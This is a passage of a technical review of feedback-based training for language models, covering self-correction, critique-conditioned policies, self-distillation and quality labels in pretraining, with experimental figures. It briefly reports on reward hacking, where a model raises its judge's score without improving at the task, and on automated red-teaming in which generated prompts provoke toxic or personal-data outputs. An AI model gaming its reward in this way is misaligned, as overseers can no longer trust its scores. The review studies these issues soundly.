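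The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) classes chain of hindsight as a way to build preferences into SFT and suggests that such methods can prepare a model for DPO. Liu and colleagues had proposed a larger role for it, as a replacement for RLHF. The evidence since 2023 doesn't support using chain of hindsight instead of DPO when a trainer has ranked pairs.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

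Showing a bad answer before a good one in training makes more sense if the model will also see a bad answer when it is used, such as its own first attempt at a program. Algorithm distillation, a reinforcement learning method, uses a similar idea. It trains a model on the full record of another agent's learning, including its failures. The aim is for the model to keep improving as its own attempts accumulate in the context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the choice of these records the critical design decision.

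*Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested pretraining language models on school mathematics in which a wrong step comes just before its correction. The trainer generally didn't need to exclude the wrong steps from the loss to keep the model from learning to make them, even when half of the solution steps contained errors.

Fine-tuning on corrections has been less reliable. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two ways supervised training goes wrong. The mistakes in a fixed dataset may not resemble the ones the trained model makes, and the model may learn to give its best answer first and then hardly change it. The paper proposes SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage improves the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage trains both attempts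 together, with a reward designed to encourage real corrections.

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, because supervised training on fixed one- and two-attempt examples depends too heavily on the examples. *DRIFT* (2026) keeps a form of supervised training but weights each recorded conversation to approximate the reinforcement learning objective.

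Reinforcement learning on joined attempts needs a rule for assigning credit. Suppose a model gets the train question wrong, tries again and gets it right. If the whole sequence receives the same reward, training also makes the wrong first answer more likely. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that giving each attempt its own credit made first attempts succeed more often, but the model then reached second attempts less often and learned less from them. The final method corrects for this by weighting each attempt by the estimated chance that all later attempts will fail, so the first answer matters most on questions where a retry is unlikely to help.

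*ReAPO* (2026) likewise applies each attempt's credit only to its own tokens, to reduce the expected number of failures before a correct answer. So the model can use a wrong answer as context for the next attempt without learning to imitate it.

In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), a model looks for something in an image and may answer too early. The method keeps each premature wrong answer as an extra training example and usually lowers its probability. The loss excludes the earlier steps that this example shares with the longer attempt. Including those steps made training unstable and lowered performance, because the current model had not sampled them. The finding that masking is unnecessary in pretraining therefore doesn't apply to this kind of reinforcement learning.

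Another way to avoid imitating the error is to remove it. *MedEvo* (2026) cuts off failed medical reasoning where it goes wrong, adds a hint in plain language and has the same model continue. It samples up to five continuations and keeps the first one that passes its checks. The training sequence then contains the sound beginning, the hint and a corrected ending, and the model wrote all of it except the hint.

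*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) instead trains on whole dialogues between a student model and a teacher. Unlike chain of hindsight, it includes the feedback in the loss, so the model also learns to write the teacher's critiques. The model can later correct itself by writing both the critiques and the answers. Models without this training tended to repeat their first answers when given feedback. This training also improved results on unrelated tasks such as Wordle and poker.

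A trainer can also use feedback that won't be available later by showing it only to a teacher model. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes current methods in which the teacher sees feedback on an action and a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. This addresses a mismatch in chain of hindsight, where the model trains with a bad answer in view but is used without one. In the example with three summaries, a teacher that saw B labelled "bad" would always write A, and the student could learn to write A from the prompt alone.

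## Can written critiques serve as the condition?

Models can learn to write answers that fit a written critique. In 2025, an online version of this method matched GRPO on mathematics and general reasoning. In a single offline round, however, training only on good answers did slightly better. The critiques in these experiments were little more than a few adjectives. More specific feedback has so far helped mainly in methods that treat it as information about a failed attempt.

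### What a score leaves out

Two very different answers with the same score get the same reward token, and a model conditioned on that token will write some of each. Written critiques would distinguish a correct but redundant answer from a compact one full of typos. A user could then ask for an answer as correct as the first and as compact as the second.

Luo and colleagues have further objections to scores. Some user feedback, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", has no obvious score. Scores also mean different things in different tasks. High scores are easy to get on simple mathematics and hard to get on a difficult coding problem, which biases a model that trains on both. A language model acting as judge often writes out its reasoning before giving a score, but training uses only the score.

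The extra detail makes critiques harder to learn from than reward tokens. Many answers share the same reward token, but the judge may write a different sentence about every answer. The model then has to infer from the wording which critiques are similar. Pretraining should help, since the model has already seen "concise" and "to the point" in similar contexts, but the task is harder if the judge describes similar answers inconsistently.

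### Words in place of reward tokens

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues replaced Quark's five reward tokens with phrases. Their method, ALT, kept most of Quark's procedure, including the repeated rounds of sampling. Their toxicity experiment used the same starting model and source of prompts as Quark, with phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic".

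ALT's average maximum toxicity was 0.082, compared with 0.148 for Quark, and its text was about as fluent. Quark's figure is lower than the 0.196 in the original Quark paper because Lloret and colleagues rescored its outputs with a newer version of Perspective API. They took PPO's figure from earlier papers, so their claim that ALT is 62% less toxic than PPO compares scores from two versions of the API. If PPO's score had fallen in the same proportion as Quark's, ALT would be about 50% less toxic than PPO.

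For summaries of Reddit posts, they fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with labels from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's 50% of the time, and Quark's to PPO's 36% of the time. For both methods, they ranked each summary only against others of the same post, which they found crucial for training. This avoids the drawback of Quark's original sorting across all prompts. They also report that ALT needed only about 20% as much training data as PPO, measured in prompts. However, ALT sampled 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on ten of them.

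A phrase in these experiments contains no more information about an output than a reward token does, since each stands for one fifth of the same ranking. Phrases probably work better because the model has already learned what words like "nontoxic" mean, whereas it has to learn the meaning of a new token during training.

The dialogue experiment supports this explanation. GPT-3.5 labelled each reply with one of four phrases, such as "Harmless and very helpful", and a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the labelled replies. GPT-3.5 also judged the results, and by its count replies in the top category rose by 49% and harmful ones fell by 50%. When Lloret and colleagues converted the same labels into numbers, such as "harmful:0, helpful:2", the model became less harmful mostly by becoming less helpful.

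### A first attempt with free text

Lloret and colleagues also let GPT-3.5 write its own critiques of the Reddit summaries, in ten words or fewer. Training on these critiques did not improve the model. After six rounds, its average score from a reward model was 2.82, compared with 2.89 before training and 3.58 for ALT with fixed labels. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the starting model 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

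Lloret and colleagues suspect the problem is the judge, GPT-3.5, which sometimes gave contradictory critiques of the same summary. In their examples, it also gave similar critiques to summaries it scored differently. On a scale from 0 to 3, "Lacks coverage depth but coherent and accurate" came with a score of 2, and "Lacks depth in coverage and context, but concise and coherent" came with a 1. Critiques this similar give the model less information about overall quality than a five-level label does.

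However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of free text. The fixed labels came from the same reward model that later scored the summaries, so the model trained with those labels was trained on the measure used to evaluate it. The free critiques came from GPT-3.5, which may favor different summaries than the reward model does.

### Training on every answer and critique

A year later, Luo and colleagues succeeded in conditioning on free-text critiques, using a larger model and a better judge. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. They put all the answers and their critiques into one dataset without dividing them into positive and negative.

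The online stage starts from this model. In each round, the trainer puts a positive critique in front of each question, samples answers and gets new critiques from the judge. The model then trains on each answer with the judge's critique in place of the positive one. If the prompt specified a "correct and clear" answer to the question about the train and the model wrote 16:15, the judge might call the answer clear but incorrect. The model would train on the answer with that description, so it would not learn to give 16:15 when asked for a correct answer.

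The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. The math questions came from Big-Math, a collection of 251,000 problems, and the general reasoning questions came from WebInstruct, which covers many subjects. GPT-5-nano judged each answer by writing a casual comment in the style of a user and a more careful summary in the style of a professional reviewer, then giving a score from 0 to 10. The main runs used the reviewer-style summary for training.

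These critiques were much less specific than the method allows. The judge was instructed to describe answers only in general terms and not to mention where they went wrong. One sample critique reads "The reasoning is sound but not complete." A remark like "the final addition is ten minutes short" would have broken the rules. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn from critiques that describe several general qualities at once, but not whether it can learn from a detailed diagnosis.

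Luo and colleagues' pipeline uses some verification, scoring and data filtering, although they present the method as free of all three. They sampled eight answers to every question, discarded questions where all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each remaining question. They gave the judge the reference answer and used the judge's scores to decide which critiques were positive enough to put in the prompt.

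### Results against filtering and GRPO

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and three general reasoning benchmarks. GRPO training used the scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its critiques.

| | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Good-only filtering, offline | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Conditioning on critiques, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4% | 43.9% |
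| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Conditioning on critiques, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In the offline stage, filtering beat conditioning by 1.6 points on mathematics and 1.1 on general reasoning. Luo and colleagues expected this because conditioning trains on noisier data. The result is still evidence against the idea that training on wrong answers helps, at least with critiques this general.

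Online training closed the gap. The conditioned model leads the best GRPO run by 0.3 points on both sets of benchmarks, which is too small to mean much. Individual results are mixed. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the conditioned model scored 25.0% and GRPO from the base model scored 20.0%, but on AIME 2025 they scored 7.5% and 13.3%.

Training settings made more difference than the choice of method. With the default settings, the conditioned model averaged 35.3% on mathematics. The 38.7% in the table comes from a run that sampled answers to 2,048 questions at a time and made four updates before sampling again. Replacing the reviewer's summaries with the casual comments lowered the average with default settings to 32.8%, still well above the base model. This is encouraging for training on real users' comments, although GPT-5-nano wrote the comments here and was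 given the correct answers.

The experiments don't show that written critiques were necessary, because Luo and colleagues did not run the same online procedure with plain "good" and "bad" labels or repeat the filtering in every round. Repeated conditioning on two labels has the same target as repeated filtering, so either run might have reached a similar accuracy.

Luo and colleagues do report one possible advantage over GRPO. Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher than the conditioned model's, though GRPO's were no more accurate. They take this as a sign that conditioning avoids reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. But the score also covered clarity and completeness, so GRPO's answers may have been better in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

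### What happens when the critique changes

Luo and colleagues checked whether the offline-trained model follows its prefix. They put each of four critiques from the offline data in front of the questions in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Critique in the prompt, shortened | Accuracy | Answers with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
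| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The prefix clearly affects the answers. Asking for an incoherent answer reduced accuracy by three quarters, and asking for unnecessary code produced code in most answers. When the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was given the same critiques in its instructions, its accuracy stayed between 76% and 78% and it never wrote code.

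Luo and colleagues conclude that training on bad answers doesn't limit performance under a positive prefix. The results fit this, since filtering scored 69.2% on the same benchmark, but they don't show that the bad answers helped.

The model follows requests about style better than requests for correctness. The first three critiques all describe a correct answer, and the judge could check every answer against a reference answer. A perfectly trained model would therefore solve nearly every problem the reference model could sometimes solve, whichever of the three critiques it was given. But accuracy fell by almost 15 points when the critique mentioned superfluous code. One likely reason is that a model can adopt a style from its first few tokens, whereas a correct answer depends on every step.

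When the positive critiques in online training included words like "concise", answers became shorter over time and the training loss became unstable. The shortening is expected, since each round of conditioning strengthens a mild preference for brevity. Removing critiques about length from the prompts fixed the problem, and answers then grew steadily longer. The trainer therefore still has to decide which kinds of praise are safe to ask for repeatedly.

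### Can a model combine praise from different critiques?

The most ambitious claim for critiques is that they let a model produce answers better than almost any in its training data. Luo and colleagues give the example of a Python function that flattens a nested list. The reference model may rarely write an ideal version, so critiques that only praise are rare too. Mixed critiques, which praise one quality and fault another, are common. The researchers hope the model can learn each quality separately and then produce them together.

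A direct test would be to remove every training example whose critique praises both correctness and brevity. The remaining data would still contain critiques such as "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong". After training, the tester would ask for "correct and concise" answers and count how many were both. The result would support the claim if such answers were more common than when the prompt asked for only one quality.

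Luo and colleagues did not run a test like this. Their offline data contained a correct answer to every question, and the positive critiques used in prompts came from that data, so the model had seen plenty of praise. The four critiques in the table above also came from the training data. Their surfing banana analogy is weak evidence that a language model can combine correctness with brevity, because it concerns an image generator's ability to combine objects.

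Accuracy dropped when the model was asked for superfluous code, which is a reason to doubt that it learned correctness and coding style as separate qualities. If it had, accuracy should have stayed roughly the same. Qualities may also be harder to combine when they conflict, as brevity and correctness often do in mathematics, where longer reasoning tends to help.

### Feedback as a goal and feedback as a state

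In feedback conditioning, the critique "the final addition is ten minutes short" describes the answer the model is about to write, so a well-trained model should answer 16:15. If the critique instead describes a previous attempt, the sensible response is to redo the addition and answer 16:25.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes this as the difference between treating feedback as a goal and treating it as a state. A model that treats feedback as a goal tries to write something that would earn that feedback. If it treats feedback as a state, it still tries to answer the user's question, and uses the feedback as evidence about where an attempt has led.

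What a model can learn from a failure depends on whether the critique is treated as a goal or as a state. A negative critique used as a goal gives the model practice at failing in a particular way, which may help indirectly through shared parameters. If the critique is treated as a state instead, it can directly change how the model answers the original question.

Hübotter and colleagues call their method self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The model first answers a question $x$ with an output $y$ and receives feedback $c$. The same model then acts as its own teacher. With the feedback in its context, it goes back over the answer and computes what probabilities it would now give to the next token at each position. Training minimises

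$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big),$$

where the teacher's distribution, on the right, stays fixed during each update. The model thus learns to make the teacher's choices without seeing the feedback, and users don't need a prefix. The teacher doesn't write a new answer, so this step adds little computation.

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and Qwen3-8B writes one that includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the teacher mainly changes the probabilities where the code sets the end of the range, whereas GRPO would penalise every token in the answer equally.

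### What self-distillation gains from feedback

On 131 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled answers. The feedback was mostly program output, such as an error message with the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same question had succeeded, the teacher also received that solution.

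Hübotter and colleagues tested which information was useful by varying what the teacher saw. The table shows the trained model's accuracy within 60 steps.

| Information shown to the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| A successful answer by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Program output and successful answers each contributed something the other lacked. Also showing the teacher the failed attempt made results worse, because the teacher tended to stay close to that attempt and explored fewer alternatives.

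Feedback is most valuable when every attempt fails, because filtering and GRPO then provide no training signal. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and trained on each one separately, using only the feedback from its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the context. The teacher could not solve any of the nine questions at the start of training, but its evaluations of individual tokens were still good enough to improve the model.

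SDPO relies on the model's ability to interpret feedback, so it works less well with weak models. Its advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller versions of Qwen3, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Uninformative or misleading feedback can also stop the model from learning.

No experiment compares SDPO with a feedback-conditional policy. Luo and colleagues tested theirs on a different model with different questions and far vaguer feedback, so we can't tell from the results which use of feedback is better. The closest comparison Hübotter and colleagues made was between SDPO and a form of filtering. They showed the teacher the feedback, had it write new answers and ran SFT on the correct ones. This reached 42.7%, about 6 points below SDPO, and required twice as many sampled answers. Correcting the model's own attempts token by token therefore worked better than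 imitating successful revisions.

### When the feedback is a matter of opinion

Unlike an error message, a judge's opinion of a conversation may be inaccurate. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called DITTO to imitate people, for example by playing a character from a novel or choosing the wrong answer that a confused student would give. A judge scores and critiques each first attempt. The model then tries again with the critique in its prompt, and the judge scores that attempt too. GRPO compares all the attempts as one group and trains the model to produce the better ones from the original prompt alone. An additional GRPO step trains the model to use critiques better.

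The critique helps the model find better outputs, but the score still determines which outputs are reinforced. This combination is now common. *More Than a Score* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes a group of recent methods that use both critiques and scores in online reinforcement learning.

DITTO averaged 0.726 out of 1 across ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. It beat GRPO on eight of the ten. Sun and colleagues evaluated about 100 examples per task, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. DITTO also samples a second output for every first one, which may account for part of the gain.

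The judge's critiques were much more specific than those in Luo and colleagues' experiments. In one simulated negotiation, the model played a seller who would accept no less than $17.30. Early in training, the judge objected that the model kept dismissing the buyer with lines like "Don't waste my time again". By step 100, the model was proposing deals, and the judge objected that their bonus schemes were too complicated.

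Sun and colleagues also tried several versions of SDPO on these conversations. Used alone, it collapsed on most measures, though not on keeping secrets. Adding GRPO helped, but the combination still did worse than DITTO. A critique of a whole negotiation doesn't point to a faulty token the way an error message can, which may be why SDPO worked well on code but not here. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that no theory yet predicts when feedback in words will improve a model or reduce the data it needs.

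A model can also be trained to predict critiques. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) adds a critique-prediction loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the model trains on both answering questions and predicting criticism. Luo and colleagues tested critique prediction on its own, using the same general critiques as in their main experiments, and average accuracy on mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The model had trained only to write short verdicts on existing answers, so it got no practice at solving the problems.

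## What happens when quality labels are used in pretraining?

Quality labels in pretraining can make a model much less toxic, or better at mathematics and code, if the user puts a suitable label in the prompt. Without a label, the model does about as well as one from ordinary training, and sometimes worse. The evidence that labelling beats filtering is less certain. Labelling did modestly better overall in 2023 experiments with small models, but the larger experiments since then have not repeated the comparison.

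The labelled outputs in earlier sections were mostly a model's answers to prompts. People wrote most pretraining text, and the judge has to grade web pages, books and program files without a prompt. The mathematics is the same, except that the whole collection of text replaces the reference model.

### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three goals, each measured automatically. A classifier scored sentences for toxicity, a detector counted names, addresses and other personal data, and a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python code. For feedback conditioning, which they call conditional training, they put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence of prose or line of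 code. Labeling each sentence or line worked substantially better than using one label per document.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the model has trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in bad sentences. Reward-weighted regression gives high-scoring text more weight in the loss, and advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a predicted score from the actual one.

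To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and averaged the classifier's estimates of the probability that each was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for standard pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training with "good" in the prompt, a reduction of more than 90%. The two regression methods improved only slightly on standard training. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but did little for the other two goals. As with Quark, the same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results.

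Conditional training largely preserved general ability. It slightly beat standard training on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and it came closest of the five methods to standard training after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. Its samples were somewhat less varied.

Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, write prompts designed to provoke bad outputs from the models. In each of ten rounds, it received some of the more successful prompts as examples and wrote 20 new ones. On toxicity and personal data, the conditional model's outputs scored up to ten times better than the standard model's. But every model's outputs were still getting worse after ten rounds, so the labels made attacks harder but didn't stop them. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data.

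### How filtering compared

Filtering came first or second on all three goals, and it beat conditional training on code style. It did worse on general ability, which Korbak and colleagues estimated by the KL divergence from GPT-3 or, for code, from OpenAI's programming model Codex. On personal data and code style, filtering led to greater divergence from these stronger models than any other method did.

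For code, however, the KL measure seems to be a poor guide to ability. Korbak and colleagues also tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed its tests. Filtering did worst of the five methods on the KL measure for code, but it solved the most problems and was the only method to match standard training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the KL measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3.

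The comparison also varies two things at once, because conditional training keeps bad text and labels it sentence by sentence, while filtering deletes whole documents. If a long, useful article contains one insult, conditional training can keep the article and label only that sentence as bad, whereas filtering must keep or delete the whole article. Some of conditional training's advantage may therefore come from its finer labels rather than from learning on bad text. A filter that removed single sentences would help separate the two effects.

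### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually add human feedback after pretraining. To test this approach, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training data and trained them on the rest with each of the five methods. None of these models matched one trained with labels from the start. The model trained with labels throughout produced 1.3 pieces of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the best model given feedback on the last half of the data and 2.3 for the best given feedback on the last tenth.

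Models trained with quality labels from the start were also harder to attack. On personal data, the adversary needed ten rounds to bring such a model to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one round.

These results suggest that preventing a model from learning bad behavior works better than training it out later. But a model with labels from the start also trains on two to ten times as many labelled tokens as one that gets them later, so the amount of feedback could matter more than its timing. Labelling only the first half of the data would help separate the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show how pretraining with labels compares with RLHF, because Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out when their version did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

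Labels may not need to cover all the data. Korbak and colleagues report that PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, showed good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data.

### Removing the prefix before the model is used

Most users don't want to put a label in every prompt, and a model that has always seen a prefix can do badly without one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, propose a cooldown to solve this. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with the name of its source website, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the documents have no prefix.

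The models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. Their scores are averages over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no prefix in the prompt. The model with standard training scored 55.7%. A model that saw website names throughout training scored only 50.3%, but the model with a cooldown scored 56.7%. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

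The prefixes still affect the model's performance after the cooldown. On a common-sense test, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

A website name often hints at quality, though it isn't an evaluation. When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7%. Marking which documents belonged together was therefore enough to improve training, even with a meaningless prefix. Quality labels also sort documents into groups, which makes experiments with them harder to interpret.

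Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used a different dataset and evaluation program and found that the cooldown method only matched standard training, with both averaging 46.7%. Their own method leaves the prefix off a random 10% of documents throughout training, so that the model can work without a prefix at any stage. This method averaged 47.8% with full web addresses as the prefix. With educational quality scores as the prefix, it averaged 46.6%, and only 47.0% when the prompt included the top score.

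The scores may have been too coarse. The dataset had already dropped documents that scored below 3 out of 5, so whole-number scores left only three levels. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), multiplied the raw scores by ten before rounding them down. The average rose to 47.3%, and the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. But a model with five blank tokens as its prefix reached 47.1%, so information about quality may explain only a small part of the gain.

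Developers use descriptive prefixes in large training runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining texts start with labels for their content type, language, domain and source. The listed fields don't include quality.

### Introspective Training

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested quality labels on a much larger scale. The goal was to make models more capable, whereas Korbak and colleagues had aimed to make them better behaved. In Introspective Training (IXT), the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B grades each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, then gives an overall score from 1 to 5 and a critique of one or two sentences.

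The feedback prefix is either the critique or one of five labels, from "low" to "high". Unlike Gao and colleagues, Cui and colleagues include the prefix in the pretraining loss, so the model also learns to predict the feedback. In fine-tuning, they put the prefix in the system message, which doesn't count towards the loss.

A judge this large adds a real cost, so Cui and colleagues include it when they compare methods by compute. With $N$ for a model's parameters and $T$ for the tokens it processes, they estimate the total number of operations as

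$$6\,N_{\text{train}}\,T_{\text{train}}+2\,N_{\text{judge}}\,T_{\text{judge}}.$$

Training the main model, which has 7.5 billion parameters, takes about 45 billion operations per token. The judge uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so reading a token takes about 6 billion operations, or 13% as many as training on it once. Generating the judge's own output takes additional operations. Each document only has to be judged once, however many times the model trains on it.

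The first experiment trained this model from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens of Dolmino, a mixture of web text, mathematics, code and other material. Only documents from Crane Math and Crane Code had labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP), along with an average that also includes four general tests.

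| Training from scratch | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.8 | 42.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| With quality labels | 50.2 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 48.7 |

Scores on the general tests improved less, and the score on one of them, ARC-Challenge, fell by 2 points. In a second experiment, the model had ordinary pretraining on 95 billion tokens before training on Dolmino. The average score was 46.8% with ordinary training and 53.1% with labels. On mathematics and code tests, IXT matched the accuracy of ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute.

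Labelling everything was no better than labelling only the two sources. It averaged 53.2% across eight tests, but that average was raised by a score of 68.5% on GSM8K, whose training questions are part of Dolmino. On the other seven tests, it averaged 51.1%, compared with 54.7% for labelling the two sources. Cui and colleagues suggest that the judge's grades are less reliable for ordinary web pages.

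### Results for more advanced models

Cui and colleagues also applied IXT to a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. They continued training for up to 34 billion tokens, using Crane Math for the mathematics tests and the Swallow Code collection for the programming tests.

| | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
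| With further ordinary training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| With further labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| With further ordinary training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| With further labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Labels improved every result for the model already trained on 12 trillion tokens. For the model already trained on 18 trillion, further training on Crane Math made it worse at mathematics with or without labels, though less so with them. Compared with ordinary training, labels raised that model's HumanEval score by 10.3 points but lowered its MBPP score by 4.7. Labelled text made up at most about 0.2% of its total training data, so the experiment did not test labelling throughout pretraining.

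The gains were smaller in fine-tuning. On three datasets of instructions and answers, labels raised the average from 36.5% to 37.7%, from 49.2% to 50.0%, and from 43.7% to 45.4%. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to earlier selection, which had already made the data more uniform. For the third dataset, they also had the judge compare examples in pairs, which separates similar examples better than individual grades do. This raised the average to 46.1%.

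Even these gains may overstate how much labels help in fine-tuning, because the labelled runs started from the model trained on Dolmino with labels, while the ordinary runs started from the weaker model trained without them. Giving the labelled model ordinary fine-tuning, for example, would show how much the fine-tuning labels added.

### The prompt label matters, and "high" is often not the best

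The table below shows how the label in the prompt affects test scores. The second column gives the average of eight tests for the model that continued training on Dolmino. The GSM8K and MATH columns are for models that trained only on Crane Math, and the HumanEval and MBPP columns are for models that trained only on Swallow Code.

| Label in the prompt | Dolmino average | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
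|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no label | 46.8 | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
| IXT, no label | 46.8 | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| IXT, "low" | 46.6 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| IXT, "medium-low" | 50.4 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| IXT, "medium" | 52.2 | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| IXT, "medium-high" | 53.1 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| IXT, "high" | 51.7 | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

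Without a label in the prompt, the Dolmino model has the same average score as the ordinarily trained model, so labelled pretraining did not make it more capable in general, or at least not in a way that shows without the label. The models trained only on labelled documents do worse than the ordinarily trained model on MATH and MBPP when the prompt has no label. Gao and colleagues saw a similar result without a cooldown. The Dolmino model probably avoided this problem because most of its training mixture had no labels.

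In mathematics, the model clearly learned what the labels meant, since the "low" label cut its GSM8K score to 28.7% and the best results came from "medium" and "medium-high". For the Swallow Code model, the best label was "medium-low", and "high" was barely better than ordinary training.

The judge's standards probably explain this, since asking for a high grade helps only if the grades reflect what the user needs. Cui and colleagues wrote the grading instructions for general prose, and the judge never ran the code. One sample critique for the lowest score includes the complaint that the text "is a code snippet, not a written pre-training document". Only about 3.5% of Swallow Code got the top grade, and Cui and colleagues describe these programs as more templated and narrower in style. Asking for "high" on MBPP produced answers averaging 1,474 characters, compared with 915 for "medium-low".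 It also raised the share of answers that failed because they tried to import a missing library from 4.1% to 11.7%.

Labels can also affect a score in ways that have little to do with ability. The original MBPP test calls each function by a fixed name. With "high" in the prompt, the Dolmino model tended to use longer names, such as `calculate_triangular_prism_volume` where the test expected `find_Volume`. It used the wrong name in 58.3% of its answers, compared with 3.9% without a label, and its score fell from 49.6% to 21.8%.

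Cui and colleagues fixed this by putting the first line of the function, including its name, in the prompt. They use this version for their other MBPP results, including those in the tables above. With this prompt, the Dolmino model scored 52.1% without a label, 59.4% with "high" and 61.5% with "low". The "low" label should not help this much if its only effect is on quality. But only documents from Crane Math and Crane Code had labels in the Dolmino run, so any label also indicated that the text came from one of those two sources. Some of the improvement may come from that, as it did with website names. Training with random labels on the same documents would show how much.

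### How much did choosing the prefix help?

Cui and colleagues picked the best prefix using the same benchmarks that they report, which tends to inflate scores. To make the comparison fairer, they also tested the ordinary model with the same prefixes and with no prefix, and reported its best result. This only partly removes the bias, because the labelled model's scores vary much more between prefixes, so picking the best one tends to inflate its score more.

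The choice of prefix makes little difference to the Dolmino average. A user who asked for "high" would get 51.7%, which is 4.9 points better than ordinary training. But the choice accounts for nearly all of the Swallow Code model's reported gain on HumanEval, which is 9.2 points with "medium-low" and only 0.4 with "high". A developer could avoid the bias by choosing the prefix on one set of problems and reporting results on another.

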